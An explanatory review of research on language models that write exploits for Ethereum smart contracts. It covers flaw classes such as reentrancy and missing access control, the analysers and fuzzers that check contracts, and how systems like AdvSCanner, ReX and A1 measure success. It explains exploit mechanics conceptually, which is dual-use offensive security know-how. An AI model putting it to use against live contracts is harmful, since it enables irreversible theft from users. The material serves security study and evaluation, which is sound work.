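# Language models that write exploit code for smart contracts, and the feedback that guides them

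## Smart contracts, their flaws and the tools that check them

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. People use smart contracts to lend, trade and pool money without a bank or broker. Like all software, these programs contain mistakes, which often let an attacker take the money they hold. Since 2024, researchers have shown that large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write working exploits for such mistakes, especially when ordinary programming tools give feedback on each attempt. Each tool establishes something narrower than whether a thief could empty the contract, and this limits what the results show.

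### Public code that is hard to change

On Ethereum, the leading blockchain for smart contracts, a contract is a kind of account. Like a user's account, it has an address and a balance in ether, the network's currency, but no person controls it. Ethereum's developer guide *Introduction to smart contracts* explains that users interact with a contract by sending transactions, each of which runs one of its functions. The function may change the contract's stored data, send ether or call other contracts. Developers mostly write contracts in a language called Solidity, which a compiler translates into bytecode, the low-level instructions that Ethereum's computers execute.

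Anyone can read a contract's bytecode, but it is hard to follow. Developers can also publish the Solidity source to earn trust, and for most busy contracts they do. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 15% of the 50,000 most active Ethereum contracts were closed-source. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes publication as established practice because it lets users and auditors see what the program will do. Websites called blockchain explorers check that the uploaded source compiles to the bytecode on the chain (*Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database*, 2026). Attackers can also read the published source.

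The code at an address usually cannot change after deployment. This is partly deliberate, since few people would want to hold a currency whose issuer could change the rules at will, but it means that developers may not be able to fix a bug by releasing a new version. The Ethereum guide *Smart contract security* describes two partial solutions. A developer can put a permanent contract, called a proxy, in front of a replaceable one, so that users keep the same address and their calls go to the current version. Or the contract can include an emergency stop, which blocks certain functions when a trusted party triggers it. But upgrades often need several parties' approval, which gives an attacker time, and an emergency stop requires users to trust whoever can trigger it. Reporting a flaw can also be difficult. Huang and colleagues note that the Linux kernel has known maintainers and a routine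 for security reports, whereas a contract's owners may be pseudonymous and impossible to contact.

Smart contract exploits can also cause losses quickly. A single transaction can move the money to an account whose owner nobody can identify, whereas an attacker who breaks into an ordinary computer system often still has to turn that access into money. Ethereum has no central authority that reverses payments, and *Smart contract security* calls stolen assets "mostly irrecoverable".

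### The DAO theft and three kinds of flaw

The best-known exception to that rule is also the best-known smart contract theft, the attack on The DAO. The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization) was a crowdfunding pool that ran as a contract on Ethereum, and an attacker began to drain it on 17 June 2016. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), published the same day by Ethereum's creator, reports that the attacker called the contract's "split" function, then called it again from inside the first call, and so collected ether many times in one transaction.

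*Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares the DAO's contract to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the notes and only then deducts the amount. Nobody can make a second withdrawal from a real machine between the payout and the deduction, but this is possible on Ethereum because sending ether to a contract also runs the recipient's code, which may call back into the sending contract before it has updated its records. This kind of flaw is called reentrancy. The fix is small, since the contract can either deduct the amount before paying or lock the function until it has finished.

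WithSecure Labs (2016) put the loss at 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund, and Sirer values it at roughly $60 million. Because of the contract's design, the stolen ether went into a "child" fund that the attacker could not empty for about 27 days. In that time the Ethereum community agreed on a hard fork, a change to the ledger that returned the funds. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. Fortune (2016) reported that September that the thief's holdings on the old ledger were worth around $7 million. Ordinary victims cannot count on a hard fork to recover their money. Sirer dates the industry's habit of commissioning audits to this episode.

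Missing access control is a simpler flaw than reentrancy, which is a mistake in the order of steps. If a programmer forgets to check who is calling a public function that creates tokens or shuts down the contract, anyone can use it. In 2017, somebody used such a flaw to destroy a library contract that Parity wallets relied on. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) estimates that this permanently froze about 500,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Nobody received the ether, which shows that a flaw can cause large losses even when no one profits.

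Contracts can also contain arithmetic errors. Solidity uses whole numbers, and a number too large for its slot may roll over to zero. Compilers since version 0.8.0 guard against this by default, but programmers must still handle rounding themselves. OWASP's *SC07:2026* (2026), part of a software-security nonprofit's list of risks, warns that any division or conversion between units can lose precision or round in one party's favour. Even a fraction of a cent matters if an attacker can collect it repeatedly. In its review of 2025, the audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) listed a rounding flaw at the exchange Balancer, a reentrancy attack on GMX and a missing access check at Cork. Huang and colleagues put the Balancer losses at over $120 million.

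All three kinds of flaw persist. OWASP (2026) ranks access control first among its ten risks for the year, business logic second, arithmetic errors seventh and reentrancy eighth. In a business logic flaw, the code correctly implements its author's rules, but the rules themselves can be exploited. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) cites studies that attribute the vast majority of losses in real attacks to such errors. They are hard for automated tools to find, because a tool that looks for known mistakes won't recognize a bad rule specific to one contract.

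### Suspecting, locating, demonstrating, repairing

The DAO's type of flaw was known before the theft. Sirer recalls that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned about reentrant contracts as early as August 2014. According to WithSecure Labs, five days before the theft one of the DAO's creators published a post acknowledging that a similar project had a recursive-call bug but assuring readers that the DAO was not at risk.

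Suspecting a flaw means saying that something of a certain kind may be wrong. Locating it means naming the function and explaining the mistake. Demonstrating it means writing code that someone else can run in a test environment to watch the flaw do harm. Practitioners call this code a proof of concept, or PoC. Repairing the flaw means changing the contract so that the exploit stops working while everything legitimate still works, which may be impossible for a contract already on the chain. Claims about AI systems easily confuse these four tasks. "The model found the bug" can mean any of the first three, and a good score on one task is weak evidence about the rest.

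Going from locating a flaw to demonstrating it is harder than it looks. *PoCo* (Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2026) requires that execution can reach the flawed code under realistic circumstances and that a concrete security violation follows. That usually means deploying several contracts, giving accounts the right balances and making calls in the right order, and a mistake in any of these makes the whole demonstration fail. *SmartPoC* (2025) compared analysers' reports with working demonstrations and found that the reports typically named a handful of functions, while the demonstrations almost always needed a longer chain of calls. *V2E* (2026) also separates whether anyone can trigger a flaw from whether anyone can profit from doing so.

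Auditors have good reasons to demonstrate a flaw with working code. An audit is an outside review of a contract, ideally before deployment, and the resulting report has to convince other people. Andersson and colleagues give the example of a contract whose documentation promises a fee of 0.0025 ether on flash loans, which are loans that the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. The code charges 25 wei. A wei is the smallest unit of ether, and this fee is a hundred trillion times too small. Rather than describe the error in a paragraph, the demonstration has a fictional user take out a loan and pay the 25 wei, and then checks the amounts. The developers can reproduce the problem at once, and they can run the same code again later to see whether their fix worked.

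Demonstrations also help separate valid reports from invalid ones. Huang and colleagues report that Code4rena, a platform where researchers compete to find flaws for money, discourages submissions written by language models because so many are invalid. A claim is easier to check when it comes with running code than when it comes with only a written description. But auditors work to tight schedules and writing a demonstration by hand is slow, which explains much of the interest in automating it. Testing the exploit on the live contract instead would mean actually stealing the funds.

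A demonstration can be an attacking contract in Solidity, a Solidity test that runs inside a test framework, or a JavaScript test script that calls the contracts from outside. A test framework is software that compiles a contract, executes it in a controlled setting and reports whether stated conditions held. Foundry, the most popular framework by 2024, uses Solidity tests.

### What each tool can establish

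**Compilers.** A compiler checks that code obeys Solidity's grammar and types, and translates it into something a machine can run. The DAO's contract compiled despite its flaw. A demonstration must also compile, but compiling shows little about whether it works. Andersson and colleagues warn that a language model may produce plausible code that compiles, runs and even reaches the vulnerable function, but never sets up the conditions that trigger the flaw.

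**Static analysers** examine code without running it. Slither, the most widely used, converts Solidity into a simplified internal form and applies more than 70 checks, usually within a few seconds. A warning means that the code contains a suspicious pattern, such as a payment sent before the amount is deducted from the recipient's balance. A safeguard elsewhere in the contract may make the pattern harmless, so a warning does not prove that anyone can exploit it.

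Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the tools on 653 real contracts with known labels. For reentrancy, Slither missed 1 of 95 flawed contracts and wrongly flagged 16 of 90 safe ones. For contracts that an outsider could destroy, it missed 108 of 220 and wrongly flagged 23 of 89. Slower methods were not reliably more accurate. Mythril, which works through a program's possible paths using symbols in place of actual inputs, took about twelve minutes per contract on the reentrancy set and missed 76 of the 95. Confuzzius, a fuzzer (a tool that runs code on large numbers of generated inputs), missed 2 and wrongly flagged 8, taking over nine minutes per contract.

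Those figures probably overstate how well the tools work. The researchers labelled reentrancy partly by looking for payments that precede updates, which is close to what the analysers look for. They also left out price manipulation and flash-loan attacks, reasoning that detection rates would have been near zero, and they cite an earlier study in which the tools tested could not detect 75% of 127 major attacks. The researchers also surveyed 150 developers and auditors, of whom 73% said they only partly trusted analysers' output, often checking serious findings by hand, and a third said they had ignored warnings because there were too many false alarms.

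**Tests on a forked chain.** A forked chain is a private copy of a blockchain's state at a chosen moment. Code can run there against the real contracts and balances of that moment without affecting anyone's assets. A passing test shows what happened when the code ran, which reading the code cannot do. How much the result shows depends on the conditions the test checks, and a test that checks only whether a call succeeded shows very little.

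Bartoletti and Lipparini note that Foundry lets a test set any account's balance and send calls in any account's name. Auditors need these powers to arrange a scenario, but an attack that succeeds because the test impersonated the contract's owner is not a real attack. Success on an earlier copy of the chain also doesn't guarantee success on the current one, where balances and prices have changed. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the contract is safe, because a single wrong call may have caused the failure.

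A **formal verifier** takes a formal specification, a precise statement of what a contract must or must not do, and tries to prove that it always holds or to find a case where it fails. Researchers have recently begun giving such specifications to language models as guidance. Formal verification can prove conclusively that errors are absent, as *Smart contract security* says, but only in a mathematical model of the contract. The two best-known tools, SolCMC and the Certora Prover, both approximate how Solidity behaves, and Bartoletti and Lipparini report both false proofs and false alarms even on fairly simple contracts.

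The example is a toy bank with a deposit function and a withdrawal function. The property to check is that a successful withdrawal leaves every other user's balance unchanged. This property is false, even though the withdrawal code touches only the caller's record. Paying the caller runs the caller's code, which can prompt a second contract to make a deposit before the withdrawal finishes, changing the second contract's balance. Certora reported the property as true. SolCMC returned "unknown" with one solving engine and "false" with another, and gave no counterexample. Certora's counterexamples, when it gives them, may describe states that the contract could never reach, so someone has to check them by hand.

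Even a correct verdict covers only the property that someone thought to write down. In the toy bank, the property fails because another customer paid in some ether at an odd moment, but nobody loses any money. Whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on what the bank is for, which the verifier cannot determine.

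## 2018 to 2024: from automated search to models guided by static analysis

Researchers had software that wrote working exploits for smart contracts several years before language models could. The early tools searched for exploits by reasoning about paths through the code or by trying huge numbers of inputs. They worked well when someone could define in advance what a theft looks like. Language models can work out what code is meant to do, so they seemed likely to help where no such definition was available. When researchers first tried them as auditors in 2023, however, their warnings were barely more reliable than guesses. By late 2024, some researchers were instead giving models a static analyser's findings to turn into attacks.

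### Exploits before language models

Krupp and Rossow (2018) built *teether*, a tool that writes exploits from a contract's bytecode alone. They started from the fact that ether can leave a contract through only four low-level instructions. One sends a payment, another shuts the contract down and transfers its balance, and the other two run a different contract's code as if it were the contract's own. They define a contract as vulnerable if an outsider can make it execute one of these instructions while controlling where the money goes or whose code runs.

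The tool, teEther, looks for paths through the bytecode that end at such an instruction. It then uses symbolic execution, Mythril's method of working with symbols instead of actual inputs, to collect the conditions under which the program follows each path. If only the owner can withdraw money, but another function lets anyone become the owner, a constraint solver can work out that the attacker should call that function first.

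Krupp and Rossow ran teEther on 38,757 distinct Ethereum contracts, and it produced exploits for 815 of them, or 2.1%. They set aside the exploits that depended on other contracts' responses and tried the rest against every account that shared the vulnerable code, for a total of 1,769 tests. Each test ran on a private network where the attacker started with 100 ether and the contract with 10. An exploit succeeded if the attacker finished with more than 100 ether, and 1,564 did, or 88%. Most of the failures occurred because the researchers had first assumed, to save time, that each contract's stored data was empty, and 112 exploits failed with the real data.

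This test is demanding because the attacker has to end up richer. But teEther could examine only one contract at a time. It would have missed a 2017 flaw that let an attacker take over several Parity wallets, because the wallet's code was split between two contracts. (A different flaw froze Parity users' funds.) When the researchers put all the code into one contract, teEther found the exploit. Its definition of theft also covered only ether. A contract can keep all its ether and still lose other tokens, or sell them too cheaply because someone has manipulated a price.

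Many of the flaws teEther found were simple coding mistakes. Krupp and Rossow had the source code of 44 vulnerable contracts. In some, the programmer had misspelled the name of the set-up function, so anyone could call it later. One contract had a reversed ownership check that allowed everyone except the owner. The researchers had no way to contact most owners, so they named no vulnerable contracts and planned to withhold the tool for 180 days.

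Other projects tried different kinds of search. *Precise Attack Synthesis for Smart Contracts* (2019) describes SmartScopy, which assembled attacking contracts automatically, and a trade-off that recurs throughout this field. Tools that overestimate what a contract can do warn of flaws that nobody can exploit, while tools that follow its exact behaviour can't handle large programs. In *Oracle-Supported Dynamic Exploit Generation for Smart Contracts* (2022), Wang, Liu and colleagues varied whole sequences of transactions and judged the results with an oracle, which in software testing is a rule for deciding whether a program has misbehaved.

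The most impressive results before language models came from fuzzing. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them further. Smart contracts are hard to fuzz because their state depends on earlier transactions, and a flaw may appear only after a long series of them. Older fuzzers replayed the whole series each time. Shou, Tan and Sen (2023) ran a leading fuzzer on a toy contract and found that it spent more than 90% of its time repeating steps it had already taken. Their own tool, ItyFuzz, saves snapshots of promising states and continues from them.

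Shou and colleagues ran ItyFuzz for up to an hour on each of 42 projects that attackers had already exploited. It found exploits for 36, in 13.8 seconds on average. It raised no false alarms, because each exploit ran on a forked chain. In the other cases, the main obstacle was an input that random guessing would almost never produce, such as a particular address or a digital signature.

Starting from the real state of the chain can expose flaws that tests on a development version miss. In August 2022, attackers took $190 million from Nomad Bridge, a service for moving funds between blockchains, 41 days after its developers had deployed a contract and initialised it incorrectly on the live chain. Their test script initialised it correctly, so neither ItyFuzz nor the project's own automated checks found anything wrong in the development version. ItyFuzz found the flaw in 0.3 seconds when run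 on a copy of the live chain.

Exploits are easier to find in projects that thieves have already robbed. Shou and colleagues also ran ItyFuzz for five minutes on each of about 45,000 active projects. It produced exploits for 21 of them that would steal assets worth a little over $500,000 in total, and it flagged common flaws in another 1,384. The shorter time limit must explain some of the lower success rate, but most active projects presumably had no flaw that a fuzzer can recognise.

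### Asking a model for an audit

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and security researchers immediately tried it on contracts. In *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that such models did not match good conventional tools, though it thought an imperfect analysis could still be useful where no tool existed.

*Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?* (David, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured how well GPT-4 and an early version of Claude could identify flaws in 52 contracts from decentralized finance, the lending and trading services that run on blockchains. Attackers had taken about $956 million from these contracts. The researchers asked each model whether each contract had each of 38 types of flaw, allowing only yes or no answers. For comparison, they scored a program that answered at random.

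| | Share of known flaws found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 740 | 4.1% |
| Claude | 36% | 578 | 4.3% |
| Random answers | 48% | 962 | 3.7% |

The paper's headline hit rate of 40% pools the two models. Random answers had a higher hit rate than either model because more of them were "yes". The models raised fewer false alarms, but more than 95% of their alarms were still wrong, and an auditor would have had to check every one. David and colleagues point out that some of the "false" alarms may have been real flaws that nobody had reported. This could improve the numbers somewhat, but they would be good only if there were many such flaws.

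The models may also have read about these attacks during training, so even their modest hit rate may overstate their ability. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote five new contracts and planted flaws in them. With 15 flaws in each contract, GPT-4 found 59 of 75, or 79%, the best result in the paper. With two flaws in each, which is closer to what an auditor normally sees, it found 2 of 10, or 20%. It raised almost the same number of false alarms in both cases, 37 and 38.

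Closer guidance seemed to help. David and colleagues took two thefts from the previous two months, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and led the models through the contracts function by function. GPT-4 found both flaws and Claude found one. The researchers already knew the flaws, so these cases are weak evidence of how the models would have done with an auditor who didn't. But the results are consistent with the models doing better on narrower questions.

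Both models are now more than three years old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The study is still a useful example of how a hit rate can mislead when it is reported without the false alarms. Its researchers also noted that an audit ideally includes a working demonstration of each flaw, which their yes-or-no questions could not produce.

### AdvSCanner: from a warning to an attack

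*AdvSCanner* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) starts with a contract in which static analysis has already found a reentrancy flaw, and uses a language model to write a second contract that attacks the first. A model could therefore score well even if it were very poor at finding flaws itself.

The system handles only reentrancy. Wu and colleagues justify this by citing the damage reentrancy attacks do and the weakness of existing detectors, which raise many false alarms and can't show how an attack would work. Reentrancy also suits the method because the attacks resemble each other. The attacking contract nearly always has to receive a payment and call back into the victim before the victim has updated its records. *VeriExploit* (2025), by Wei, Cai and colleagues, describes an earlier project that used this common structure as a template for generating attacking contracts without a language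 model. Attacks on badly designed lending rules have no such standard structure.

Static analysis supplies what Wu and colleagues call attack flows, the paths an attack could take through the victim's code. According to Wei and colleagues, AdvSCanner extracts these flows from Slither's reports and has the model complete a template of an attacking contract. The model therefore doesn't have to identify the faulty function or work out the general form of the attack.

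The model can still make mistakes in the details, so AdvSCanner compiles the attacking contract and checks whether the attack triggers. If either step fails, the system passes the result back to the model for another try, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop. The attack test catches code that compiles but doesn't carry out the attack.

*AdvSCanner* reports a success rate of 76.41% in its published abstract, against 6.92% and 18.97% for two baseline methods. Its abstract in the conference programme gives 85.90%, against 32.05% for the best baseline. Neither abstract gives the number of contracts. The first three percentages each match a whole number out of 390, and the other two each match a whole number out of 78, which is a fifth of 390. Perhaps the first set counts individual attempts, with five for each contract, and the second counts contracts. This is a guess, and the programme may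 instead have carried results from an earlier draft.

In both versions, AdvSCanner beats the best baseline by more than 50 percentage points. It combines the analyser's guidance with feedback from compiling and running the code, and these headline comparisons do not separate the two. They therefore do not show how much of the gap a model could have closed with that feedback but no analyser.

Wu and colleagues also report a case study in which the system cut auditing time from 24 hours to about three. One case isn't enough to establish a typical saving, but the tool would plausibly help most with the slow work of writing a demonstration by hand. Wei and colleagues object that this kind of testing can miss cases and gives no formal guarantee that the generated contract triggers the flaw. Their own system covers six types of flaw and does about as well on AdvSCanner's dataset.

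### Starting from the contract's rules

At the same conference, Mojtaba Eshghie and Cyrille Artho of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology presented XploGen, which guides the model with a specification of the contract's business logic. The specification describes what the contract should allow. It also serves as the oracle, so a series of transactions counts as an exploit if it gets around the specification. Artho and a member of the AdvSCanner team had both worked on the 2022 oracle project.

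Eshghie and Artho created XploGen partly to make better data. Researchers often label a contract as vulnerable because another tool flagged it, so a new tool that scores well on such labels may only have learned to reproduce the old one's results. Eshghie and Artho also complained that datasets concentrate on low-level flaws such as reentrancy and seldom include actual exploits.

The XploGen experiments covered 104 synthesized pairs of a vulnerability and an exploit. The exploits succeeded against the targeted part of the contract 57% of the time and took 3.5 transactions on average. This rate is not directly comparable with AdvSCanner's 76%, because AdvSCanner repeated one well-known kind of attack, while XploGen targeted rules that differ from one contract to the next. However, synthetic flaws may be easier to exploit than those that a contract's developers and auditors missed.

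The specification also needs a source. *LogicScan* (2026), a later system for finding business logic flaws, criticises earlier work with language models for struggling with unfamiliar types of contract without good documentation or established development practice to draw on. An expert who has to write down a contract's rules before the model can attack it has already done a good part of the audit.

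### What an analyser adds and what it gets wrong

The best argument for starting with an analyser is that it gives the model less to read. David and colleagues tested the effect of length by pasting the full text of imported library files into one of their planted contracts, which increased it from about 1,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 8,800. GPT-4 found 12 or 13 of the 15 flaws in the short version, depending on a setting that controls randomness, but only 2 in the long one. The test used a single contract and an old model, but it shows how much irrelevant code could reduce the number of flaws a model found in 2023.

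An analyser's report also makes feedback more useful. If the report identifies a function as possibly vulnerable to reentrancy, the system can check for reentrancy specifically. A model without a report needs another definition of success, such as the profit test that Krupp and Rossow used.

Flaws that the analyser misses never reach the model. This may be tolerable for reentrancy, since Slither missed almost no flawed contracts in the tests by Abdelaziz and colleagues, but it is a much bigger problem for business logic. Studying the source code also could not have revealed the fault in Nomad Bridge, which was in the contract's state on the live chain.

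False alarms are the other problem, and small test sets make them look less serious than they are. In the comparison by Abdelaziz and colleagues, about half the contracts had reentrancy flaws, and roughly 85% of Slither's warnings were correct. *Evaluations and Analysis on 76354 Smart Contracts*, from Doublade, a research project that combined several analysers, reports that Slither produced 498 reentrancy warnings across those contracts, of which only 9% were correct. The two studies used different contracts and labels, but the results probably differ largely because most real contracts don't have the flaw. Even a tool that rarely mislabels a safe contract will then produce mostly false alarms.

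Slither's long list must also have missed at least nine real cases, because it contained about 46, while Oyente, an older analyser, found 55 with only 108 warnings.

Running the attack filters out some false warnings, because an attack on a safe contract should fail. *V2E* and similar systems use this to separate warnings that matter from those that merely fit a pattern. But an attack can fail either because the warning is false or because the model wrote a bad attack, and the system can't easily distinguish the two. If nine warnings in ten are false, most failed attacks will be the result of false warnings, and the few real flaws that the model failed to exploit will be hidden among them.

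Letting an analyser decide where the model looks also assumes that the analyser is better at finding flaws. In 2023 this was a safe assumption. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò and Rizzo, 2026) tested it again for reentrancy, using 432 real contracts and 143 small ones written to isolate particular patterns. The study checked all the labels by hand and concentrated on modern versions of Solidity. The leading language models outperformed most of the existing detectors, many of which still reflect outdated patterns and obsolete versions of the language. Reentrancy is the flaw that analysers have targeted longest, so if models have overtaken most of them here, guiding a model this way may now do more harm than good.

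## 2025: running the code as the test of success

In the summer of 2025, two research teams published systems that let general-purpose language models attack many kinds of smart contract. Both teams counted an attempt as a success only if the generated code ran and had the required effect. They reported success rates of 63% for A1, published in July, and up to 92% for ReX, published in August. These figures are not comparable because the teams defined success differently and gave the models different amounts of help.

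In 2018, teEther already judged exploits by running them, and in 2024 AdvSCanner did the same for reentrancy. But neither A1 nor ReX relies on a static analyser or limits the model to one kind of flaw. Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou, who built A1, had also worked on the 2023 study in which more than 95% of GPT-4's alarms were wrong. Running the code should remove most false alarms, which are common. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that roughly 75% of 4,364 contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploitable.

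### Profit or a broken rule

The two systems work in broadly the same way. A model reads a contract's source code and writes an attack on it. Ordinary software then compiles and runs the attack in a test environment. If the attack fails, the model gets feedback and can try again a limited number of times.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presents A1, a system that judges an attack's success by whether it makes a profit. A1 runs each attack on a fork of the blockchain from a chosen past moment. It converts any tokens the attacker has gained into the chain's own currency, then checks whether the attacker has more of that currency than at the start. This conversion lets A1 detect thefts of other tokens, which teEther could not do.

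The attacker starts each Ethereum test with 100,000 ether and $20 million in tokens pegged to the dollar, so the model doesn't have to arrange a flash loan. This makes the test somewhat easier than a real attack, because a real attacker would have to pay any fee on the loan and might not be able to borrow as much.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt to Pwn*, used a broader test for ReX. They sorted flaws into eight classes, such as reentrancy, access control and arithmetic, and wrote general safety rules for them. An exploit succeeds if it breaks at least one rule in a clean test environment, for example by withdrawing money without permission, predicting a supposedly random number or leaving the contract permanently stuck.

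One test used a real incident in which a contract failed to check who was calling it, so anyone could create its tokens without paying. The model's exploit only created the tokens, while an expert's version also sold them. ReX counts the model's version as a success, but under A1's test it would count only if the tokens could be sold at a profit.

Neither test is better for every purpose. A profit test would have missed the Parity flaw, which froze around $150 million without making anyone richer, while ReX has a class for contracts that stop working. But Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may count exploits with no economic importance and may miss attacks outside the eight classes. In ReX, the model also writes the test that checks its exploit, although the fixed rules limit how far it can grade its own work. The researchers inspected successful exploits by hand and found none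 that the rules would have missed, but this gives less assurance that the rules don't count exploits that do no real harm.

The models also started with different information. ReX told them where the flaw was, so it mainly measured whether they could exploit it. A1 gave them a contract, or a few related ones, and left them to find the flaw. This was still easier than searching the whole blockchain, since every contract in the test had already been attacked.

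### ReX on small contracts and real ones

Xiao and colleagues first tested ReX with five models on 114 contracts from SmartBugs-Curated, a standard collection of small, labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with working exploits for 73 contracts (64%), and Qwen3-Plus did worst, with 33 (29%). The published average for Gemini is slightly higher, at 67.3%, because it weights each class of flaw equally, so the four front-running contracts (where an attacker profits by getting a transaction in ahead of someone else's) together count as much as the 30 reentrancy contracts.

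The "up to 92%" in the first version of the paper matches Gemini's score on arithmetic flaws, 13 of 14 contracts. These were unusually favourable targets. The test framework worked reliably only with recent versions of Solidity, so the researchers had language models rewrite the contracts for version 0.8.26, then had to switch off that version's built-in overflow protection to preserve the flaws. This is a reasonable way to imitate old contracts, many of which are still in use, but it makes 92% a poor guide to how often a model could exploit modern contracts.

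They concluded that the choice of model and the type of flaw mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. The scores are consistent with the claim about model and flaw type. Across all five models, 76% of attempts on arithmetic flaws succeeded, compared with 47% each for access control and reentrancy. Returning error messages to the model for repair raised success from 27% to 58% in their tests, though some of that gain presumably came from having more tries.

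The researchers also found that a contract's size and complexity had little effect on whether the models could exploit it, but their evidence is thin. They list 29 reentrancy contracts, all between 11 and 54 lines long. The ones that the models exploited averaged 30 lines and the others averaged 39. This is a small difference over a narrow range, and it suggests that longer contracts are harder to exploit.

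The real contracts in the study were much longer, from 110 lines to nearly 1,600. They came from 38 attacks between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers left the code unchanged. Gemini produced working exploits for four of the 38 incidents, or 11%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 managed one each. Many real attacks involve several contracts, and the models did poorly on these, so length can't be the only reason for the drop. The abstract of the paper's current version mentions this weakness and says that models can "often" exploit flaws within a single contract, which is a more modest claim than the 92% figure.

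AI systems have since done even better on the SmartBugs collection. Zhang and colleagues reported in July 2026 that their system had exploited 98 of 104 contracts from the collection, or 94%. They caution that the comparison with ReX is imperfect, because the models and the criteria for success differ. A score this high leaves little room to measure further progress. The contracts and a lot of commentary on them have also been public for years, so a newer model's success may partly come from having seen the answers in training.

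Xiao and colleagues also tested whether developers could make exploits harder for a model to write. They took 16 contracts that Gemini or GPT-4.1 had already exploited and altered the code without removing the flaw. Most single changes, such as splitting the logic between contracts, left success rates at 81% to 88%. Adding decoy flaws reduced the rate to 75% for Gemini and 69% for GPT-4.1. All the changes together reduced the rates to 44% and 38%, respectively.

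Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers chose contracts on which a model had succeeded, and a model that succeeds once may fail the next time by chance. Decoys and convoluted code would also hinder honest auditors, who have to read the same contract. Finding and fixing the flaw would be a better use of the effort.

### One A1 result, three success rates

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 real incidents from Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain. They ran six models twice on each incident, 432 runs in all, and allowed up to five attempts per run. The average run took about six minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 minutes with OpenAI's o3-pro. The experiment cost around $335. They then used the results in an economic model of attackers and defenders.

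| | Runs that succeeded on the first attempt | Runs that succeeded within five attempts | Incidents solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 of 72 | 39 of 72 | 23 of 36 |
| o3 | 9 of 72 | 31 of 72 | 19 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 72 | 18 of 72 | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3 MoE | 3 of 72 | 13 of 72 | 8 of 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 72 | 12 of 72 | 10 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 72 | 11 of 72 | 8 of 36 |
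| All models | 32 of 432 | 124 of 432 | 26 of 36 |

The paper reports three success rates for o3-pro from the same runs, including 54.2% of runs (39 of 72) and 63.9% of incidents (23 of 36). The per-run rate is the best estimate of how often a single run would work on incidents like these. The per-incident rate is higher because it counts an incident as solved if either of its two runs succeeded.

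The highest rate, 88.5%, is o3-pro's 23 out of 26 incidents. Gervais and Zhou counted only the incidents that at least one of the six models had solved, which removes the ten hardest after the fact. This is a fair way to compare the models, since the same incidents are missing for all of them, but it is a misleading measure of what o3-pro can do. By the same calculation, the six models together would score 100% however many incidents they failed to solve.

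The results also varied a lot from run to run. If o3-pro solved 23 incidents in 39 successful runs, it must have solved 16 of them both times and seven only once. Someone who ran the model once on one of those seven could easily have concluded that it couldn't carry out the attack.

The paper also gives a success rate of 16.8% for all 432 runs, which conflicts with its tables. The successes for the six models add up to 124, or 28.7% of the runs, and a separate table of successes for each incident has the same total. If the tables are right, the text understates A1's overall success rate by more than 40%, so the error is unlikely to be an attempt to oversell the system.

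### What the extra attempts added

The second attempt raised the share of successful runs by an average of 9.7 percentage points across the models. The third added 3.7 points, the fourth 5.1 and the fifth 2.8. These gains sum to 21.3 points, more than the stated overall rate of 16.8%. Adding the 7.4% of runs that succeeded on the first attempt gives 28.7%, which matches the tables.

Gervais and Zhou treat the gains as a sign that the models reasoned about the feedback. But a model that retries without feedback will also succeed sometimes. If every attempt had the same 7.4% chance of success as the first, 32% of runs would succeed within five attempts, slightly more than actually did. That calculation overestimates how often retrying without feedback would succeed, because it assumes that all the incidents are equally hard. The easy ones get solved first, so later attempts are mostly on hard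 ones.

The second attempts of o3-pro are better evidence that a model can learn from its failures. It succeeded on 10 of its 72 first attempts (14%), then on 17 of its 62 second attempts (27%). If it had only been retrying blindly, its success rate should have fallen, because the easiest cases were already solved, so it probably learned something from its failures. For the other five models together, the rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.4%, which could easily be chance. The rate for o3-pro fell to 13% on the third attempt and lower after that.

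It would be easy to settle this by giving some models the feedback and letting others retry without it.

### The comparison with fuzzers

The 63% in A1's abstract is close to o3-pro's 63.9% but comes from yet another calculation. It covers only the 27 of the 36 incidents that come from tests of a fuzzer called VERITE. A1 solved 17 of these, and the older fuzzer ItyFuzz solved 10. An incident counts as solved by A1 if any of the six models solved it in either of two runs, so A1 had up to 12 runs, with five attempts each, to solve each incident.

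VERITE itself solved all 27, as it was bound to, because its developers had published only the cases in which it succeeded. The selection also favours other fuzzers, since an incident that one fuzzer can solve is more likely to be solvable by another, and it excludes any attack that only a language model could find. A1's lead over ItyFuzz is therefore more impressive.

However, four of A1's 17 successes earned approximately nothing. Gervais and Zhou checked these by hand and kept them because the exploits involved the underlying flaw. That is defensible if the aim is to find flaws, but less so when the test of success is profit. Without them, A1 solved 13 of the 27 incidents, or 48%. All 10 of ItyFuzz's successes earned at least $17, so A1's lead shrinks from seven incidents to three. ItyFuzz also raised five false alarms on the set.

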